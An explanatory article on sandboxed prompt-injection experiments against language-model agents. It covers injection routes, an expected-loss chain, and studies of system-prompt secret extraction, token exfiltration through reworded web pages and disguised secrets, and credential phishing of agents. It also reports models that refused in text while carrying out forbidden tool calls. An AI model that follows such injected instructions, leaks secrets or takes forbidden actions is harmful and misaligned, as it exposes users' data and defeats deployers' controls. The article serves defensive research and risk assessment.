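# What sandboxed prompt-injection tests show about language-model agents with real tools

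## The steps from an injected instruction to actual damage

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term in 2022, borrowing from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a poorly secured website runs them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes both attacks to software that mixes trusted and untrusted text. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, although recorded incidents were relatively few (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

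A model that follows an injected instruction has, at that point, only produced text. Whether that text causes damage depends on the software around the model. An agent is a language model that such software, often called a harness, runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a task, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions. The model responds with either prose or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The call has no effect until the harness executes it. The harness then adds the result, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls a "tool observation", to the model's next input, and the loop continues until the task is over. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes this division of labour as the model proposing, the harness mediating and the environment changing.

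An AI office assistant at a small firm might be able to read an employee's inbox, send email in her name and edit the firm's customer database. When she tells it to deal with the morning's mail, the model first writes a tool call to list the new messages. The harness returns them, including one from a customer who has moved. The model then writes three more calls, to find the customer's record, change the address and send a confirmation. This assistant has considerable privilege, which is the term for what its credentials and tools allow it to read, send, change or delete.

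The attacker's text can reach this assistant by two routes. In direct injection, someone types it into the assistant as a request. In indirect injection, it arrives in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early account of the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing's chat service, among other systems. It showed that planted text could control whether and how an application called other software. Willison prefers to call a user's own attempts to trick a model "jailbreaking", while the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) counts a user's malicious input as direct injection. The indirect route matters most for the office assistant, because the employee has little reason to attack her own mailbox and anyone who knows her address can write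 to it.

### From a message to a loss

Five things have to happen before a hostile email costs the firm anything. Their probabilities, multiplied together and then by the average size of the loss, give the expected loss from one attempt:

**Expected loss per attempt = P(reach) × P(call | reach) × P(pass | call) × P(effect | pass) × P(harm | effect) × L**

1. P(reach) is the probability that the attacker's text enters the model's context, meaning the text the model receives. A spam filter lowers it, and so does an employee who never has the assistant open the message.
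2. P(call | reach) is the probability that the model, having received the text, writes the tool call the attacker wants. It depends on the model, on its instructions and tools, and on the attacker. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the model or a defence responds, can be expected to do better than someone who sends one fixed message.
3. P(pass | call) is the probability that the authorisation boundary lets the call through. An authorisation boundary is a rule, enforced outside the model, that decides whether the harness may execute a proposed call. One example is a destination allow-list, a fixed list of the only addresses or hosts to which the agent may send anything. Where the firm has set no rule, this probability is one.
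4. P(effect | pass) is the probability that the permitted call does what the attacker intended. The receiving mailbox may no longer exist, or the database may reject a malformed record.
5. P(harm | effect) is the probability that the effect causes a loss before somebody notices and undoes it.

L is the mean loss over the cases in which every step succeeds, measured in money or another unit the firm chooses. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps, so the product follows from the chain rule and does not require the steps to be independent. The product describes one attacker goal at a time. Leaking the customer list and corrupting it are separate goals with separate chains, and if their losses add, so do their expected losses. When an attack needs several calls, such as a search of the inbox and then an outgoing message, P(call | reach) has to cover the whole sequence, and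 P(pass | call) has to cover every decision along it.

The authorisation step is easy to overrate. Dong and colleagues point out that conventional permissions control whether an agent may use a tool, but do little to control which information may go into each argument, for what purpose and to whom. Under such permissions, an assistant that is allowed to send email is also allowed to email the customer list. The call has the right form, so the sending tool accepts it. Dong and colleagues therefore distinguish syntactic validity (the call fits the tool's interface) from semantic authorisation (the operation and the information in it are allowed for this task and this recipient).

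Some evidence suggests that the model's conduct and the authorisation rule are separate factors. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models with and without software that blocked forbidden calls. The software made those calls less likely to go through, but the models attempted them at the same rate with or without it. A firm that installs such a rule can therefore expect attempts to continue, and their continuing does not mean that the rule has failed.

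*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides the path into seven stages instead of five. Two of them are persistence, in which the attacker's foothold outlasts the first session, and lateral movement, in which it spreads to other systems. The five-step chain includes both under the effect and its harm. The paper recommends judging an application by its exposure along the whole chain, not only by its susceptibility to injection, which would apply equally to the five-step chain.

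### Where a test stops along the chain

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack trials that meet the study's own definition of success. Studies define success at different steps between the injected instruction and actual damage, so two attack success rates may measure different things.

The simplest experiments plant a synthetic secret, or canary, which is an invented value that unlocks nothing. If it appears in an output or a tool call, it has leaked. Other experiments supply mock tools, which record a call or return a prepared answer but do nothing outside the test. Mock tools that share an artificial state form a simulated environment. In an invented mailbox, for example, a "sent" message later shows up in the sent folder. In a live test, real software executes the agent's calls on accounts and systems the testers own. A live test needs a sandbox, meaning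 technical limits on the files, network and processes that running software can reach, so that a successful attack stays inside the experiment.

A reply that contains a canary is at best indirect evidence about P(call | reach), because the model has written prose and made no call. A mock tool records the call itself. Dong and colleagues captured proposed arguments on a local machine and say they measured policy-violating generation, "not completed network exfiltration". Cartagena and Teixeira are equally explicit that their benchmark records what a model attempts, not what a downstream system would permit. In such designs, P(effect | pass) is zero by construction for effects on the outside world. P(reach) is usually one, because the experimenter puts the hostile text in front of the model, whereas an attacker has to find a way to get it there.

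### Two deployments of one model

Suppose a laboratory tests the model behind the office assistant without giving it any tools. It shows the model a few hundred emails with injected instructions and counts how often the reply goes along with them. Also suppose the firm runs two versions of the assistant on this model. One reads the inbox and displays a summary as plain text, and the other can also send email and edit the customer database. The laboratory score is the same for both because it depends only on the model and the test.

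| Step | Read-only version | Version with sending and editing rights |
|---|---|---|
| The content reaches the model | Any stranger can write to the inbox | The same |
| The model issues the attacker's call | It may write one, but the harness offers no sending or editing tool | It can write a valid email or a valid change to a record |
| The rules let the call through | Nothing can execute it | Yes, unless a rule restricts recipients or records |
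| The call takes effect | No | The email leaves, or the record changes |
| Loss before anyone notices or undoes it | None from leaks or altered records; a false summary may mislead the reader | Customer data in a stranger's hands; orders shipped to wrong addresses |

For the read-only version, one factor in the product is zero, so the expected loss from leaked or altered data is zero regardless of the lab results. For the version with full rights, every later factor may be close to one, and L could be the value of the whole customer list. A test without tools measures at most part of P(call | reach), so it cannot distinguish the two versions.

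People who work on these systems also say that the damage from an injection depends on what the agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum writes that an injection with limited impact inside a tightly sandboxed agent could cause data theft or unauthorised system changes in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. OWASP writes in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* that severity depends largely on the business context and on how much agency the designers give the model. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* (2026), considers a browser assistant that can only summarise low-risk and one that can send emails or process payments a high-impact target. All three judgements are based on how such systems work, not on a measured comparison of one attack in two deployments.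 Such a comparison is hardly necessary, because an injected instruction to send an email can't succeed if no software can send it.

Read-only access prevents leaks only if the assistant has no way to send data out. Willison warns that an agent can leak data through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks, because the web address can contain the stolen text. A summary window that loads remote images therefore gives the assistant a way to send data out that the firm may never have listed as a tool. Even without such a channel, the assistant can still give a false summary. An employee who pays an invoice because the assistant described it as approved carries out the attacker's action herself, outside the authorisation boundary.

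Zhu and Cai observe that a model can reason well but have no authority to act, while a weak model can have broad credentials. A model with an excellent score on injection tests and full rights over the database may expose the firm to more expected loss than an easily injected one that can only summarise. If P(call | reach) were truly zero, every deployment would be safe from this kind of attack, but no finite number of trials can establish that it is zero.

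If a firm has settled on its tools and rules, every other factor stays the same, so a model half as likely to obey an injected instruction should bring half the expected loss. The score can therefore still rank models, provided that the behaviour a laboratory saw in a model without tools carries over to the same model with tools.

### Why the model may behave differently once it has tools

An agent's context contains material that a chat test leaves out. Tool descriptions specify what the model can do and often what its job is, and results from earlier calls may include the attacker's text a second time. The model also has more than one turn. An attack that needs three calls in the right order can fail at any of them, but each additional turn is another opportunity for injected text to influence the model, so the net effect could be to raise or lower P(call | reach).

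Two experiments show that tools can change the outcome a good deal. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models mock tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and asked for things the rules of the field forbid, such as access to patient records. In some runs of every model, the model refused in its text but carried out the forbidden request through a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal by the final message, written after all tool calls had finished, so these refusals came too late to prevent the forbidden calls. There were still 219 such cases when the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) included an instruction to check authorisation before every call. Changing only the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57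 in the most affected.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests with and without tools. Among the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, they measured the share that led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. It ranged from 10 percent for Command R 7B to 52 percent for Qwen3-14B. Part of the difference between chat and tool use may come from wording, since only the versions with tools named the tools. Command R called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low share is less reassuring than it looks. The system prompt mattered here too. A safety reminder lowered the share from 37 to 11 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, and encouragement to use tools raised it from 25 to 49 percent for Mistral 7B.

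In both experiments the harmful request came from the user, not from text injected into an email, so none of these percentages can stand in for P(call | reach) in the office assistant. But they do undermine the assumption behind the ranking. A model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to its tool calls, and a system-prompt sentence that the laboratory did not use may change the result by more than the gap between two models. Only a test with tools can show whether having tools makes a model more or less likely to follow an injected instruction.

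### Leaks and altered records

Security engineers separate harm to confidentiality, where information reaches someone who should not have it, from harm to integrity, where someone changes or deletes data without authority. The office assistant can harm confidentiality by emailing the customer list to a stranger, and integrity by changing the bank account number in a supplier's record or deleting an order.

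Deletion and disclosure differ at the last step of the chain. A firm with good backups can restore a database, so P(harm | effect) for a deleted table may be small if someone notices within the hour, but a backup can't recall a sent email. The teaching slides in UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* include the phrase "disclosure has no undo" and an example in which an agent reviewing a stranger's code finds a hidden request to upload a secret key. A saved checkpoint of the files does nothing against this attack. A permission prompt helps if the user reads it. A sandbox that limits file access stops the agent from reading the key, and one that limits network access stops it from sending the key. If the hidden request had been to delete the project's files, the checkpoint would have been the most useful of these four defenses.

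Violations of data integrity may go unnoticed. A missing table is soon obvious, but one altered digit in an account number can stay in the database until a payment goes wrong, and by then the backups may contain the alteration too. A canary can reveal a leak, but to find an unauthorised change, the tester must compare the state of the database before and after the run.

Sending email belongs partly under both headings. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical email agent much like the office assistant and lists phishing messages to the victim's friends among the possible attacks. Such a message need not leak anything, but it abuses the employee's name and cannot be unsent.

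### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an injected instruction can lead to a data leak at all. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The office assistant's mail account alone provides all three, since old messages are private, new ones can come from anyone, and the account can send mail. Willison describes a GitHub connector that also combined all three in one tool. It could read private code, read public issues that a stranger might have filed, and publish changes that exposed the private material.

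This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities. Meta's options for its email agent are to process only messages from trusted senders, to work without sensitive data, as in a test environment, or to send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Capability isolation splits the agent so that the part reading untrusted content has no access to secrets and cannot act. The trifecta can be used to determine whether the attack is possible, but the probabilities are still needed to estimate how often it would succeed against an agent with all three capabilities.

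The test also covers only theft. If the firm stops the assistant from sending email but still lets it edit the database, an attacker may be unable to steal the data but could still alter the records. Meta's rule closes this gap by widening the last of the three properties to "change state or communicate externally". Under the rule, until injections can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session unless it is supervised. Meta adds that a design that follows the rule can still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning.

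The weakness that lets an injected instruction cause damage is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran the company's compiler on their own code and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The compiler held authority from both the company and the customer, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have written the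 debugging output using a capability supplied by the customer, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not have supplied one for it.

The office assistant is a deputy in the same position. A stranger who cannot edit the customer database emails the assistant, which can, and asks it to make the edit. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this case is worse than Hardy's. A classical confused deputy can be repaired, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it receives one run of tokens and predicts the next, with no built-in distinction between instruction and data. He advises designers to plan for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. In the formula, that means setting P(call | reach) to one and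 looking at what remains.

He also passes on a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While reading a stranger's email, the office assistant would have only the stranger's privileges, which do not include editing the database or writing in the employee's name. The rule is sound, but it would also stop the assistant from updating the record of the customer who has moved house, because the mail server cannot distinguish that customer from any other stranger asking for a change.

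## Experiments with planted secrets and no working tools

In the simplest injection experiments, researchers put a made-up secret, called a canary, in a model's context and tell the model not to reveal it. These tests need no mailbox or database, a leak harms nobody, and a text search can score the results, so researchers have been able to run them on hundreds of models. The results only show how a model responds to the attacker's text, which is the second step of the chain.

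### From stolen prompts to guarded secrets

Early experiments treated the whole system prompt as the secret, because many commercial products consist of little more than a public model and a private prompt. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito sent up to 105 short attack queries per prompt to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat. They counted a prompt as approximately extracted when the attacker's best guess contained at least 90 percent of its tokens (word fragments) in the right order. They recovered 68 percent of prompts from the least vulnerable model and 95 percent from the most vulnerable. Because they knew the true prompts, they could check whether a model had made up its instructions, which people who claimed to have extracted the prompts of commercial products usually could not do.

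A short random secret shows whether a leak is real, because a model can't invent the right string. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists several public games that have used one: Gandalf, in which players talk a model into revealing a password; Tensor Trust; and a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. Each covered between two and nine models. The paper reports that attacks players invented in Tensor Trust also worked on real applications, which is some reason to take the games seriously.

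Researchers have also continued to test whether attackers can extract whole system prompts. *Just Ask* (2026) used code agents as attackers and reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models they tried. The models differed mainly in how many turns of conversation this took.

### Nevan: one secret, 363 models

In a project called Nevan, Serpa and colleagues then ran the secret-guarding game on the whole catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. After removing duplicates they had 363 entries, and they froze the list on 6 October 2026. Every model received the same system prompt, which contained one random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it in any form. The string is called the flag, a term from capture-the-flag contests in computer security.

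The attacker was OpenCode, an AI coding agent running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. It played the user and could try several techniques, switch languages and react to refusals. Software between the attacker and the target searched each reply for the exact flag and recorded the exchange. It also blanked out the flag before passing the reply on, so the attacker could tell that it had succeeded but could not use the flag in another conversation.

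The flag was leaked by 296 models, which is 82 percent of the catalogue and 86 percent of the models that answered. Another 50 models did not leak it, and the remaining 17 could not be tested, for instance because they accept only audio or had been withdrawn. Four models released after the freeze also leaked the flag.

Most of the captures came early. A single request for a translation into French worked on 116 models, and the other prepared techniques brought the total to 234. Techniques from the research literature added two. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59. When the researcher steered it through the remaining models, they gained one more. In that last phase, three families of attack produced no captures in more than 500 conversations each, against about 50 models.

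Each technique was tried only on the models that had resisted the earlier ones, so the counts per technique cannot be compared. French accounts for 119 captures, but Serpa and colleagues point out that it was also tried first.

Serpa and colleagues counted a model as captured if it leaked at least once, however many conversations that took. The 82 percent is therefore the share of models that leaked to a persistent attacker, not the chance that any given attempt succeeds. A model that would leak once in a thousand conversations and one that leaks every time both count as captured. They did not repeat attempts for each model and technique, and they give no confidence intervals.

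Many of the newest models kept the flag: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 all leaked it. The large laboratories seem to have made their latest models better at resisting a user who wants the system prompt. There are exceptions, however. GPT-5 kept the flag, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked it. Hermes 3 405B, an older open-weight model, also kept it, although its 70B version leaked it to a request involving French. Some of these differences may be luck, because there was only one flag and the number of attempts varied between models.

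Nevan's attacker is the user, whereas the office assistant's attacker is a stranger who writes to the inbox. Nevan's target models also have no working tools, so they can only talk. A model that keeps a secret in conversation might still take a forbidden action if it had tools. Cartagena and Teixeira's models refused a forbidden request in prose while carrying it out through a tool.

### The Framing Gap: a secret and a tool that only records

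Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, use a setup somewhat closer to an agent. Their model receives a web page, the harmless task of summarising it, and an invented session token. A policy in the model's instructions allows it to send the token to only one trusted host and forbids it to show the token to the user. The attacker controls only the text of the page.

The model then makes a single decision, either to call a sending tool with a destination and some content or to finish with a message to the user. The sending tool is a mock that records the call and opens no connection. Rahman and Kim count a leak if the recorded call would send the token to any host except the trusted one, or if the message to the user contains the token.

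In each trial, the model sees a clean page in one run and a poisoned version of the same page in another. The attack succeeds only if the model leaks the token in the poisoned run but not in the clean one.

The first tests used ten classes of overt attack, including plain commands, instructions hidden in the page's code, poisoned search results, encoded text and appeals to urgency. OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked the secret in none of 200 trials, while the smaller gpt-4o-mini leaked it in 10 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5 percent. Results from overt attacks alone don't show that capable models have largely overcome the problem.

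The next family consisted of eight pages, each containing a request for the same leak. One request was plain and served as a baseline. The other seven either presented the leak as routine data handling, such as a required form field or a checksum, or used a destination whose name resembled the trusted one. On these pages, gpt-4o leaked in 64 of 160 trials (40 percent) and gpt-4o-mini in 62.5 percent. Three of four additional open-weight models showed a similar increase from the overt family to this reworded one. The fourth, Mistral 7B, leaked in about a quarter of trials on both.

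The 40 percent is an average over eight pages whose success rates varied widely. Two pages obtained the token from gpt-4o every time, and three never did. One of the two that always worked on gpt-4o never worked on gpt-4o-mini. A different choice of pages would have produced a different average, so the figure is weak evidence about gpt-4o in general.

To test how much the result depends on exact wording, Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of the two most successful pages and ran each paraphrase ten times on gpt-4o. For one page, the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a mean of 52 percent and a standard deviation of 45. The other page had succeeded every time in its original wording, but its paraphrases averaged 14 percent. Some decline is to be expected because the pages were chosen for their high success rates.

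Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tries three of the five paraphrases of the stronger page has about a 96 percent chance that at least one works. That figure assumes the attacker already has a page that works. When Rahman and Kim wrote thirteen new pages around new pretexts, all 130 trials failed. Pages that put a new pretext into the structure of a successful page did better than the new pages but worse than the paraphrases. Most of an attacker's effort would therefore go into finding the first page that works, and if that page were published, other attackers could skip this step.

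### Whether the model was guarding the secret at all

Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality policy to test whether it had been protecting the token and the reworded pages had got around it. Without the policy, the overt attacks still failed every time, and the reworded pages succeeded in 38.1 percent of trials, compared with 31.9 percent with the policy in place. Rahman and Kim conclude that the policy had very little effect. On their account, gpt-4o ignored the overt commands because they looked unrelated to the task and followed the reworded ones because they looked like part of it.

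The account fits the data, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the policy. Two runs of the reworded pages under the same conditions differed by 8 percentage points (64 and 51 leaks in 160 trials each), more than the 6-point difference between the runs with and without the policy.

Rahman and Kim also tested a stricter policy, which listed the forbidden ways of passing on the token and added that the model must not transmit it "in any form". Leaks on the reworded pages fell to 0 in 120 trials. When they kept the list but dropped the catch-all phrase, the model leaked the token in 39 of 80 trials. So gpt-4o could follow a confidentiality rule if the rule was broad enough. Rahman and Kim consider this the easiest defence they tried and the least dependable, since it relies on the model applying a few words to every future pretext.

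The attack could be detected, even though the model missed it. A separate copy of gpt-4o-mini, whose only task was to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 reworded pages it was given and no clean ones. This is a best case, because its prompt described the behaviour it had to detect.

### Which defences closed the gap

Rahman and Kim compared several defences on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. One defence, SecAlign, is a published version of that model with extra training to ignore injected instructions. Channel separation, a weaker, related defence, puts the web page into an input slot marked as data but doesn't include the extra training. The "encoded secret" column covers attacks with instructions to disguise the token before sending it.

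| Defence | Leaks on reworded pages | Leaks with an encoded secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
| Channel separation | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% | 0% |
| Planner and reader split | 0% | 0% |

In this set-up, SecAlign worked against a standard injection of the kind it was trained to resist. It complied in 0 of 20 trials, while the unprotected model complied in all 20. Its protection didn't extend to keeping a secret in a tool-using agent, a task outside its training. Rahman and Kim decline to rank the three set-ups that leaked because they ran each only once.

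The zeros in the last two rows differ because they follow largely from how the systems were designed. An allow-list refuses every call to an unlisted host, and the study defines a leak through the sending tool as a call to an unlisted host, so the result was certain without an experiment. In the split design, a planner writes the tool call without seeing the page, and a reader summarises the page without holding the token. The paper does mention one slip by the planner in 100 trials. The split agent produced an adequate summary for nine of ten clean pages, but summarising is an easy test for this design because the planner can decide what to do without knowing what the page says.

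Rahman and Kim wrote a guard that blocked any outgoing call carrying the token to an untrusted host. By definition, it stopped every undisguised leak. They then used pages that asked gpt-4o to disguise the token before sending it. These attacks succeeded in 56.7 percent of trials without the guard and 50 percent with it. A second guard undid the disguises they had thought of and stopped all of those attacks, but in every trial it missed one disguise they had left out of its design. A guard that has to recognise the secret will miss forms its designer did not foresee, a problem that checking only the destination avoids.

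### Zero leaks in 48 trials on ChatGPT

Rahman and Kim also tried their pages on the ChatGPT product, using their own account. They planted a synthetic secret in the conversation, put the poisoned pages on the public web and asked the assistant to summarise them. The secret never appeared in a reply in 48 valid trials. The 95 percent confidence interval for the leak rate is 0 to 7.4 percent, so the result is compatible with a leak in one trial out of fourteen.

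Rahman and Kim could not see inside the product, so they do not conclude that OpenAI had added an effective defence around a vulnerable model. They list five possible causes: a different underlying model, a browsing tool that cleans up pages, a dedicated injection detector, a stricter system prompt, or the fact that they looked only at replies, which may be the easiest place to filter.

That last possibility weakens the comparison. In the laboratory version, the model had a sending tool, and the reworded pages worked by getting the model to use it. The product test involved no such tool, so this type of attack lacked its usual means of sending data out. The 48 trials are good evidence that ChatGPT did not repeat the token in its summaries of these pages, but they provide almost no evidence about how it would behave with a connected mailbox.

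### Old models and newer evidence

All six models in the main experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and gpt-4o is now several generations behind OpenAI's best model. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on current models, so its percentages should not be used for a system built today.

Its broader lesson, that attacks with fixed wording understate the risk, has held up in newer tests. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4 percent of tasks. The experimenters then revised the attack for each task until it worked or they had made 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95 percent against the other five. Benchmark designers have also adopted inconspicuous injections. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) generates injected instructions that must read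 like something the user could plausibly have asked for, with no alarming or overriding language.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both kept Nevan's flag secret in a text-only test, but revised injections succeeded against them on 65 and 93 percent of tasks, respectively, in *BrowseSafe++*. Claude Sonnet 5 revealed the flag but had the lowest injection success rate of the seven agents. The two studies used different attackers and goals, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results don't support the idea that a model that can keep a secret in conversation will also resist injected instructions as an agent.

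### What a leaked canary proves

A string of 16 random letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so a model that produces the right one can't have guessed it and must have taken it from its context. A single leak therefore proves that the model can reveal a secret from its context under the conditions of the test, despite its instructions. That is enough for some decisions. For example, Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts altogether, and that advice does not depend on how often any particular model leaks.

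A leak alone does not show that the injection caused it. A model might also include the token in its answer to an innocent request. Rahman and Kim's matched pages address this, although a single pair can mislead because a model's output varies from run to run. Let p be the probability of a leak on the poisoned page and c the probability of a leak on the clean page. If the two runs are independent, the share of pairs that count as successful attacks is

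**Score = p × (1 − c)**

If the model never leaks on clean pages, the score correctly equals p. But if the injected text has no effect, p equals c, and the score is c × (1 − c), which can still be as high as 25 percent. A study with this design should therefore publish the clean leak rate beside the score. The score is unlikely to mislead much in the Framing Gap experiment, because summarising a page doesn't call for sending a token anywhere.

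### What it leaves open

The leak rate for a canary may differ from the rate for a real credential. Serpa and colleagues note that the risk changes if the system prompt calls the same 16 characters an API key or the key to a customer database, and that a model may then guard them more carefully. Rahman and Kim found a related effect in the attacker's text. They took a page that had worked in all ten trials and changed only the field meant for the token and the field's short justification. The token leaked in 0 of 20 trials when the field was named as a credential, and in 10 of 40 when it was named as an arbitrary identifier. Nobody seems to have systematically measured how a secret's meaning affects leaks, which Serpa and colleagues name as a next step.

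A planted-secret test also begins with the secret already in the model's context, whereas in practice the secret has to get there first. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, and found credential problems in 520 of them. Debug logging accounted for 73.5 percent of the vulnerabilities, because agent software often feeds a program's printed output back to the model. A firm that keeps its database password out of such output blocks one way for it to reach the model, and planted-secret tests don't measure that protection.

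Whether a secret in the agent's reply would reach an attacker depends on who the user is. In Nevan the attacker is the user, so a reply containing the flag delivers it to the attacker. In the Framing Gap experiment the user is innocent, and a token in the reply goes to the person who asked for the summary. Only the recorded calls were attempts to send the token elsewhere, and a firewall or a dead address could still have stopped them. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only when the attacker's target string appears in the arguments of an action the agent calls.

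A canary cannot detect unauthorised changes, and success rates for attacks with other goals are a poor guide to how often such changes occur. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41 percent of tasks whose goal was only to influence the answer, but on 8 percent of those that required a change in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81 and 29 percent. If the office assistant runs on a similar model, a high rate of manipulated answers may overstate the risk to the customer database, but an 8 percent success rate would still be far too high for an assistant whose inbox anyone can write to.

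A test in which nothing leaks is the weakest evidence, because the next attempt might have worked and the scoring may have missed a leak. An exact search for the flag overlooks a version that is translated, encoded or split into pieces. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), experimenters told eight commercial models to protect a number and then asked them ordinary, unrelated questions. They could often infer something about the protected digits from the answers alone, and in a more realistic set-up they recovered complete Social Security numbers from an agent. A search for the number might not have detected these leaks.

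### Placeholders, random strings and realistic keys

The token in the Framing Gap experiment was SECRET_12345. Rahman and Kim describe it as high-entropy, meaning hard to guess, but it looks more like a placeholder from a programming tutorial. A model might reveal it more readily than a real key because it is obviously worthless. A model might also detect the test and behave more carefully than usual. The first effect would overstate the risk to real keys and the second would understate it, and the published results do not show which is larger.

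Models may behave differently when a test looks artificial. In the ChatGPT test, the product refused when given one type of page, saying that the page contained only a placeholder. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) identifies 13 test instructions, covering several kinds of unrealistic set-up, that were especially likely to make a model mention unprompted that it was being tested. Neither result isolates the effect of the secret's appearance. To do that, an experimenter would have to keep the page and task the same and vary only the secret, from an obvious placeholder to a random string to an invalid key in a real provider's format.

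Until someone does this, the sensible choice is probably a secret that looks real but unlocks nothing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends invented names, addresses and record numbers in realistic formats.

A unique string also makes the detector look better than it is. The string occurs nowhere else, so any match is a leak, and a filter that searches for it will never block a harmless message. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that the false-positive rate is zero almost by definition under these conditions. Real secrets are harder to identify. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched real conversations between programmers and chatbots for API keys, and a manual check of 209 candidate conversations found genuine secrets in only 111. A filter with that many false alarms would annoy the firm's staff daily. If the protected value were an ordinary phrase,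 such as the name of an unannounced product, even an exact text match could turn up in harmless email.

The detectors can also miss leaks. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools that plant a canary word in the prompt and check for it in the reply. They concluded that the canary checks in both tools were ineffective at detecting prompt leaks because of how the developers had implemented them.

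### A secret with one legitimate destination

In the experiments so far, the model never had a good reason to pass the secret on, but real credentials are meant to be used. For example, an agent working as an office assistant may have to send a password to the customer database every morning and to nobody else. A test that counts every appearance of the password in a tool call as a leak would wrongly include this required use.

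Some designs leave the problem out. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) places canaries in the model's context and keeps the real credentials in the software that runs the tools, where the model can't see them. This is a reasonable way to build a product, but the test excludes credentials in tool-call arguments, where agents often use them. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes the problem in its test of what agents disclose, with scenarios in which the same content is appropriate for one recipient and inappropriate for another.

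The fullest treatment is *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models invented login details for 15 fictional services. In each phishing scenario, the rules of the test did not authorise the destination to receive the details, for instance because its address was misspelled or its connection was unencrypted. A matched legitimate scenario differed only in using the authorised destination. The agents used simulated web pages on the experimenters' own machine, and leaks were scored from a log of the values submitted. This scoring method carries over to injection tests, but the leak rates do not, because the scenarios deceive the agent about the destination and contain no injected command to override the user's task.

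When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, leak rates ranged from 19.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 31.2 percent of cases. Over a third of its leaks came from one of the eight kinds of deception, in which the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted. Opus 4.8 submitted the password in 90.6 percent of the unencrypted cases, compared with 9.4 percent when the address was misspelled. A test of this kind has to state in advance whether an unencrypted login at the right address counts as a leak. Ahmed and colleagues did so by authorising only the official host over a valid encrypted connection.

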